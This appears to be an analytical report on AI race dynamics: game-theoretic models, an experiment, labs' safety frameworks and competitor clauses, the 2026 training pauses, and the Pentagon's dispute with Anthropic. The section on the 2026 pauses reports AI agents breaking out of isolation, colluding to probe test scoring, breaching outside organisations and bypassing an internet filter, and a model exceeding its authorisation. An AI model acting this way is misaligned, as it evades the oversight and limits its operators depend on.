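Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow precautions to make a difference. Two states each choose to race, at a safety level of 0.85, or to pause and be completely safe. A racing winner therefore causes a disaster 15 per cent of the time, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state can still win, so a "pause" here means going slowly enough to take every precaution. The other quantities are:

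- *C*, the cost of losing control of the AI, where a safe win is worth 1;
- *W*, the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (losing safely is worth nothing);
- σ, uncertainty about the technology, which makes a lead in capability less decisive;
- *L*, a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice.

A state whose rival is pausing will also pause if

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × [1 − exp(−(1 − *s*)/σ)] × *L* − 1,

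where *s* is the safety level of a state that races. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced. For two evenly matched states, whose *L* is 0.5, the formulas give:

| | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

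Both states race below the first figure and pause above the second. Between the two figures, each state will pause if it expects the other to, so a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

*W* has much the same effect as enmity. If officials come to see the contest as winner-takes-all, so that *W* rises from 0.7 to 1, they must consider losing control about twice as bad before a mutual pause can hold. Uncertainty about whether a lead would bring victory makes a pause easier, as the last row shows. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive. A government that says the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the world is claiming both that *W* is high and that a lead is decisive.

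Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see the loss of control as costly, which would make a pause more likely. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, new safety institutes and Biden's 2023 executive order. But Trump has revoked that order, and opinion polls are weak evidence of what governments would give up. Their evidence shows that concern about AI has spread, but not that officials in Washington or Beijing put the cost above any of the thresholds in the table.

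Other work also treats trust as the main obstacle. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions usually used to justify an American race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that if both hold, racing would increase the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy. On this view, each state would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, and would race only if it expected the other to. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative shared risks to his models could create conditions for cooperation.

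This may not reassure governments that already believe they are in a winner-takes-all contest. Each side would have to believe in the shared danger and know that the other did too.

### An experiment with a simplified race

People may not behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a simple race with paid participants recruited online. They paired the participants and told each to act as a company competing for "technological supremacy".

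In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player with more steps won a bonus worth £2, but could suffer a setback that wiped out all earnings from the race. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development faced a 10, 60 or 90 per cent risk of a setback, depending on the group, and one who had done so half the time faced half that risk.

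The researchers registered two main predictions in advance. They expected players to choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected players' general attitudes to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Among the 338 participants in the main regressions, the average share of unsafe choices was 56 per cent in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and 64 per cent in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later.

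Players were also more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, with odds more than twice as high in one of the regressions. This fits the models, in which one side's corner-cutting forces the other to follow. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057) in the type of regression they had registered in advance. The pattern may also have arisen because some pairs were more reckless than others.

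The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen safe development, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was only just significant (*p* = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

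The experiment's participants were online workers playing for a few pounds, not developers, and no countries were mentioned. Every participant had a rival and played under the same rules, so the experiment could not show whether competition itself made people less careful. The setback also hurt only the winner, whereas the disaster in the models hurts everyone. A direct test of national framing would give two groups the same task and tell only one of them that the competitor was a hostile nation.

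### Whether a secure lead makes room for safety

A developer loses least by slowing down when no rival is close behind. Some supporters of racing therefore want the United States to build a large lead first and then use it to take time for safety. Aschenbrenner's proposal to offer China a deal once America is clearly winning follows the same logic, and Roussel and colleagues write that a frontrunner "may pause from a position of strength".

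The formula *s* = *D*/*e*, where *s* is the leader's level of safety, *D* is its lead and *e* is its rival's enmity, supports part of this. A bigger lead allows more safety, and the leader can take every precaution once its lead is as large as its rival's enmity. That requires a lead of 0.5 when enmity is 0.5. When enmity is 1, the lead must be large enough for the leader to take every precaution and still match a rival that took none.

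*D* is a difference in capability, so skipping tests moves a team forward in the race without adding to *D*. Better research, more chips and export controls that hold the rival back all add to it. But a rival may take such controls as proof that it must not lose. If they widened the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and raised Chinese enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the level of safety that the leader could maintain would fall slightly, from 0.4 to 0.375. The numbers are invented, but they show that a government can widen its lead without gaining more room for caution.

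The follower may also keep racing after the leader slows down. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, suppose that losing control is as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 1), *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1. Two evenly matched states both race, and the chance of disaster is 15 per cent. If one state has a lead of 0.3, it pauses while the other keeps racing. The chance of disaster then falls to just under 3 per cent, but the leader has about an 18 per cent chance of losing, compared with 5 per cent if it had raced too. This is the best formal support for the argument, although a government that thinks defeat would end the nation might not accept that risk of losing.

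Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a weak or only moderately hostile follower holds back from risky technology until it catches up, while a highly hostile follower close behind the leader takes the risk. A leader may be able to persuade a follower to hold back by offering something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of supremacy are high, such rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is the right size. A government that treats every discovery as a national secret would find it hard to offer such a deal.

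A country's leading company also cannot always use the whole national lead for safety. If its nearest competitor is another American firm, a developer that slows down may be overtaken at home long before China catches up. In the earlier example, the leading company could maintain a safety level of only 0.04 because of its domestic competitor, although the lead over China would have allowed 0.4. Only a rule or agreement covering all the American companies could let them use the rest of the lead for safety. A secure national lead is therefore a poor reason to put off domestic rules, because without them the companies would probably use up the lead competing with each other.

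## Rivalry and pauses in companies' safety frameworks

Models of a race predict that a developer with a close rival will cut back on precautions. A safety framework is a developer's attempt to commit itself in advance by publishing which capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The three best-known frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, make some allowance for competitors.

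### From a test result to a decision

A framework needs a capability threshold, a set of required safeguards, and a rule for what happens if the safeguards are missing. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied until February 2026, clearly has all three.

One threshold in Anthropic's framework was the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it had to meet the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard, which required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts to misuse the deployed model and security that could protect its weights from criminals, terrorists and most other non-state attackers. Anthropic expected the security work to occupy 5 to 10 per cent of its staff.

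Anthropic ran its full tests when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. That meant a gain equivalent to four times as much training computation, or six months of accumulated improvements. If Anthropic could not show that the model was well below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and reported it to the board.

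If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would first try interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping its weights on an isolated network. If those were not enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic expected the stronger steps to be rare.

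OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases such a model. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well, and promises to halt further development until it has specified them. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject.

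The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". A model that reaches one can go on general release only after an internal governance body accepts a written case that it is safe. In all three companies, the people who decide whether a safeguard is good enough are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

### What each company permits when a rival is less careful

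OpenAI added a competitor clause to its safety framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

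The last condition matters most. If two companies both follow this rule, they can't keep lowering each other's standards indefinitely, because each must stay just above its rival. But a third company with no such rule can lower the standard for both. OpenAI also judges for itself whether its adjustment adds much risk, and once one dangerous model is available to the public, a second may seem to add little risk.

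Before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, a footnote in its 2025 policy already provided a similar way out. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own, because its share of the added risk would be small. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

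Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is the vaguest of the three. It presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they protect society only if every relevant developer uses them. It adds that whether Google adopts them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Google has since revised the framework.

Anthropic used to promise safeguards, with an exception if rivals were careless. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company promises to delay a model only in specified competitive situations.

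| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | A company plan, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Safeguards before release, and during development for Critical models | Safeguards matched to each capability level |
| Effect of a less careful rival | No commitment to delay | May lower its requirements | May not adopt some safeguards |
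| Main condition | Publish an analysis and get approval from the board and a trust | Stay more protective than the rival | None as specific |

As written, these provisions address competition between developers in general, and none treats a Chinese competitor differently from an American one.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and the strictest safeguards would be very hard for a single company to achieve.

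Biology is an example of the first problem. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Ambiguity alone does not explain why Anthropic had to drop the pledge, because the old policy was already to treat the model as dangerous in such cases. Anthropic complained that its own uncertainty was a poor argument for getting other companies and governments to act, so this reason also depends on what competitors were doing.

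To support the third reason, Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights. RAND described the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

The introduction to Anthropic's new policy argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

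Anthropic may also have had a more immediate reason. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its newest model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause, because the ASL-3 security it required was already in place. The next threshold would have required protection against theft by states, which Anthropic did not claim to have.

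National security was not among the stated reasons for dropping the pledge. The announcement mentions it only in the quotation from RAND and in a list of considerations that should inform the debate on AI safety. The policy treats foreign states mainly as possible thieves, which is a reason for more protection. One of its thresholds concerns AI that could speed up research enough to disrupt "the global balance of power". Anthropic recommends that a developer with such a model defend it against top-tier states, but says that developers bound by a credible shared safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats. An agreement between rivals would therefore make security less demanding and a pause easier.

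To take the opening section's three questions in order, the decision clearly changed, because Anthropic replaced one published commitment with another. The people who made the change gave competition and politics as their reasons. Competition between companies could explain nearly all of the change.

Rivalry between states probably had an indirect effect through the second reason. Anthropic had hoped that governments would impose similar safeguards on everyone by the time its models became dangerous, but it found that policy had moved towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth". One of the main arguments for that shift was that America must beat China, as the companies' 2025 submissions to the White House showed. Dislike of regulation and ordinary lobbying also contributed to the shift, and Anthropic's account doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

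### One model under the old and new rules

Suppose Anthropic is training a model that may be able to do most of its researchers' work, and the company cannot yet protect the weights from a foreign intelligence service.

Both versions of the policy set a threshold at roughly a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the annual gain. In the new policy's example, if effective computation (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) grows 9-fold in a normal year, it grows 81-fold in a year at double the rate. In this case the evidence is mixed, and Anthropic's staff cannot agree whether their model will cause such a doubling.

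Under the old rules, Anthropic would have had to apply at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to protect against theft by states, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It had never fully defined that standard, but had promised to do so before training or deploying such a model. The detailed rules on missing safeguards covered ASL-3. If applied to ASL-4, as the general pledge implied, they would have required Anthropic to take interim measures and, if those failed, to delete the weights and pause the training of similar models.

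Under the new rules, a model counts as crossing the threshold only if Anthropic determines that it has. The July revision also narrowed the threshold. A model does not cross it if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it by as much, leaving overall progress steady. If the evidence is mixed, Anthropic could keep training. It would still have to publish Risk Reports on its models every three to six months that describe the dangers remaining after its safeguards.

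If Anthropic did decide that the model had crossed the threshold, its obligations would depend on its competitors:

| Competitors | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| None is close | Adequate safeguards or a pause | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is no longer significant |
| Some are close, and all have strong safeguards | Adequate safeguards or a pause | Match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
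| One is close and has weak safeguards | The same, but Anthropic may lower the required safeguards and must say so | No commitment to delay |

In the case described in the last row, Anthropic would have to compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of going ahead and describe its efforts to get the industry regulated. If the argument that others were just as dangerous played a major part in the decision, the report would need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on its policy. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause when the policy did not require it, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

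The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summarises the change as dropping a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models if somebody else did so first. This is a little unfair to the new policy, because a footnote in the old policy already allowed something similar. It is also too generous in one respect, because the commitment to delay can lapse without any competitor releasing anything. It lapses if Anthropic lacks clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that its closest competitors are careful.

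Rivalry between states could greatly affect which row applies, although the policy does not mention it. Suppose every American developer had strong safeguards and a Chinese developer was close behind. Anthropic would need strong evidence about that company's precautions before the second row applied. Distrust and secrecy between the two countries would make such evidence hard to get, so the last row would apply even if the Chinese developer was careful. The reasoning behind the first row is the same as in the formula *s* = *D*/*e*, in which a leader can be cautious only in proportion to its lead.

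The two commitments to delay also cover only models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A third commitment applies to all the risks that Anthropic prioritises. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at no greater cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model. If the hypothetical model could instead design new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to the most likely routes to such a weapon, but it makes no commitment in any of the three rows to delay such a model. The old policy expected ASL-4 safeguards for a closely related capability.

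### The pauses of 2026

Within months of Anthropic's rewrite, Anthropic and OpenAI had each paused some of their training. The pauses followed incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had gained access to other organisations' computers. Neither company paused because tests showed that a model had crossed a capability threshold without the necessary safeguards in place.

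The largest incident was the break-in at Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test would be scored. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

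OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared its latest models for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

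OpenAI's framework probably played some part in the hold on the largest run. In early August the company said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had Critical capability in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it confirmed that the model did. The framework required OpenAI to stop development until it had specified suitable safeguards. The hold is consistent with that rule, but also with a company's ordinary reaction to an embarrassing break-in.

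OpenAI itself decided when this pause was over, and began releasing Astra on 3 September. The problem recurred on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got round a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. Associated Press instead linked the second pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It is unclear when, or how fully, it resumed.

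Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

These decisions are good evidence that rivalry does not always override safety concerns. Commercial competition and a belief that America must stay ahead would both normally push a company to release a model on time. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but did not. It gave the model's conduct as its reason and did not mention China.

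Companies have commercial reasons for caution too, however. Businesses are unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and a second break-in would have exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and regulation. The pauses were also mostly short and partial. Outsiders know only about incidents that companies have disclosed or others have found. CNA reports that AI companies often revealed break-outs weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

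Rivalry between states explains very little of these pauses. It may help explain why they were not longer, but competition between the companies would explain that equally well. Anthropic's reported six-week delay of its next model in November fits the same pattern. The company chose to wait even though it had ended its pledge to pause nine months earlier.

### The calls for a shared slowdown

In a July letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies asked the US government for the means to slow automated AI research, but did not ask their employers to stop work immediately. Signing required much less of the employees than an actual pause would, but the letter is evidence that many people inside the companies did not regard the current pace as safe or inevitable.

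Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September, less than two weeks after Anthropic reported its own pause. Like the letter's signatories, he wanted countries to cooperate, and he also proposed coordination within the industry. Anthropic committed itself only to his proposal for independent evaluators. This is consistent with its February policy, which separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. A sceptic could answer that a company gives up little by calling for a shared slowdown when it expects others to refuse. The pause in August and the delay in November are better evidence of Anthropic's intentions, because it gave something up in both cases.

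President Trump rejected a shared slowdown within two days. Axios reported that he considered a "strong and smart" president the only guardrail AI needed, and later that month he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". One of his reasons was rivalry between states, since he believed that whoever won AI would win overall. But his administration also opposed much domestic regulation on other grounds and accused the companies of trying to protect their lead, so fear of China may not have been decisive. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, which concerned internal controls and outside auditors.

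Some executives also see AI development as a race with China. Rendall and colleagues quote an August 2026 essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In September he suggested the industry did not need to slow down together. He also said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If so, believing in a race with China did not stop him from holding back a model he considered unready.

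Trump's refusal did not prevent companies from pausing on their own. OpenAI's second pause, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's six-week delay all came after it. But the refusal made a law binding all American developers less likely, and such a law would have removed much of Anthropic's stated reason for abandoning its pledge. Rivalry between states has therefore probably affected these frameworks most by discouraging the government from restraining competition between companies.

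## Military contracts and limits on how models may be used

Safety frameworks mostly cover what a developer does before it releases a model. The developer's usage policy sets out what customers may do with the model after release. In February 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use, and declared the company a risk to national security when it refused. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

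### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms to let these agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon accepted both limits at first. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

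That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so other developers selling to the Pentagon would face the same demand.

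Anthropic had different reasons for its limits on weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons, an objection that could lapse as models improve. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables practices that existing law does not address. For instance, software can combine scattered records about millions of people, which no team of analysts could do by hand. Better models would make that problem worse. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose.

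Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

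The Act gives defence orders priority, but it is far from clear that it would let a president rewrite a product's terms of use. This was never tested, because the administration apparently dropped the idea of using it within days, according to Lawfare. The two threats also contradicted each other, since using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while a designation would treat it as a danger.

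Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He said the company was endangering American lives and national security. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

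These posts were securitising moves because in them two officials with great authority claimed there was a threat to the nation and its troops, and announced measures well outside normal procurement. Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began to comply almost immediately, so the audience within the executive branch accepted the claim, or at least acted on it. Judges were a second audience, and they could ask for evidence of the threat.

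On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes. He justified this with a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. In it, Michael called Anthropic hostile and the threat unacceptable. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under one of the statutes (A&O Shearman, *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*). In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the directives and the designation before her on 26 March, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. It weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage the military's access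 to AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

### How two courts reached different results

The final rulings came a month apart:

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from the defence act for 2011 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
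| What the law covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Need for a hostile motive | Yes | No |
| Procedural failures | Serious | Harmless |
| Freedom of speech | The government retaliated for criticism | The government acted over a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

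Lin read the statute in her case as a law against covert attacks. Congress passed it for fear that hostile suppliers might slip malicious code into military systems, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them in negotiations.

She also found that the facts did not support the warning in Michael's memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. According to undisputed evidence, Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what military users ask. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same. Anthropic differed only in having lost the Pentagon's trust, largely because of the company's public criticism.

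The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its own regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the one in this case while he was negotiating the contract. Nothing in the record showed that officials had considered a milder measure. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. Lin ruled against the company on one main claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

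In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, interpreted "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

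Their argument then takes four steps:

1. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop it doing certain tasks.
2. Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing work that government users requested, more than once.
3. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about which military uses their contract allowed.
4. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that Anthropic would design a later model to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted.

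The weakest step is from the third to the fourth. Anthropic's two disputed limits were contract terms, and it had no technical means to enforce them, according to the California record. The refusal that the government repeatedly cited in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. The D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Almost any developer could manipulate its model by that standard.

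The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, which should catch obvious refusals. But testers cannot try every request that might come up in a war, and a refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed. The majority's fear was therefore reasonable as a general worry about AI models, but it is harder to see why it justified designating only Anthropic.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic has since cited her opinion in asking for a rehearing. Republican presidents nominated Henderson, Katsas and Rao, so the judges did not divide along party lines.

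The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The different statutes explain why a hostile motive mattered in only one court, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech, since both considered much the same events. Lin pointed out that Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the D.C. Circuit's holding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term. Both motives were probably present. The contract dispute explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but the public criticism better explains why the government acted so fast and tried to cut Anthropic off from companies whose work had nothing to do with defence.

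On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, but they show that the September ruling may be overturned.

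For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Civilian agencies can still buy it.

### The case for letting the government decide

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither has comparable power over a software company's directors. The America First Policy Institute filed the only brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Judges Katsas and Rao similarly wrote that the president and the defence secretary must balance the risks.

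Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. But even a limited need for approval hampers an army, because a commander under missile attack can't wait for a supplier to respond.

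Michael gave a broader reason on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He said Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development and battlefield management, and asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If contractors can't use Claude to design weapons, software that depends on it may be useless to them. But his description goes well beyond the two limits Anthropic says it insisted on.

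Limiting the military to "lawful" uses also gives less protection than it may seem to. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban the weapons, and the department can rewrite the policy. The argument from democracy is strongest where a legislature has debated a use and set limits on it. It is weaker where officials write the rules for a technology they want to use, or where the law is older than the technology, as Anthropic argued about surveillance.

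The Pentagon has a strong case for buying from another supplier. Lin accepted that it could do so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. By Thayer's own standard, a company that declines the government's business has done nothing wrong. The designation went further and stopped contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. The government told Lin that ordinary procurement rules could not deal with the risk from subcontractors, but she noted that Michael's memorandum never mentioned that risk and that existing rules seemed to cover it.

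The government's own conduct suggests the danger was smaller than officials claimed. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's summary of CNBC's reporting. By April, the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. Officials may have had no good substitute in either case, but an agency that truly feared sabotage by Anthropic would be unlikely to give the company's newest model a role in its cybersecurity.

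### When a refusal becomes a commercial cost

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a biological weapon. Under the majority's reasoning, a developer's ability to train models this way can make it an unreliable supplier. The developer then has to weigh the harm that a refusal prevents against the business it could lose if the Pentagon objects.

Keeping a safeguard could cost a company much more than the contract in dispute. Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $100 million a year. The company estimated that the full set of measures, including the ban on commercial dealings, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If the loss were $2 billion, a 5 per cent chance of designation would have an expected cost of $100 million, equal to the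 contract's maximum value for a year. A company could therefore rationally drop a safeguard even if it thought punishment unlikely.

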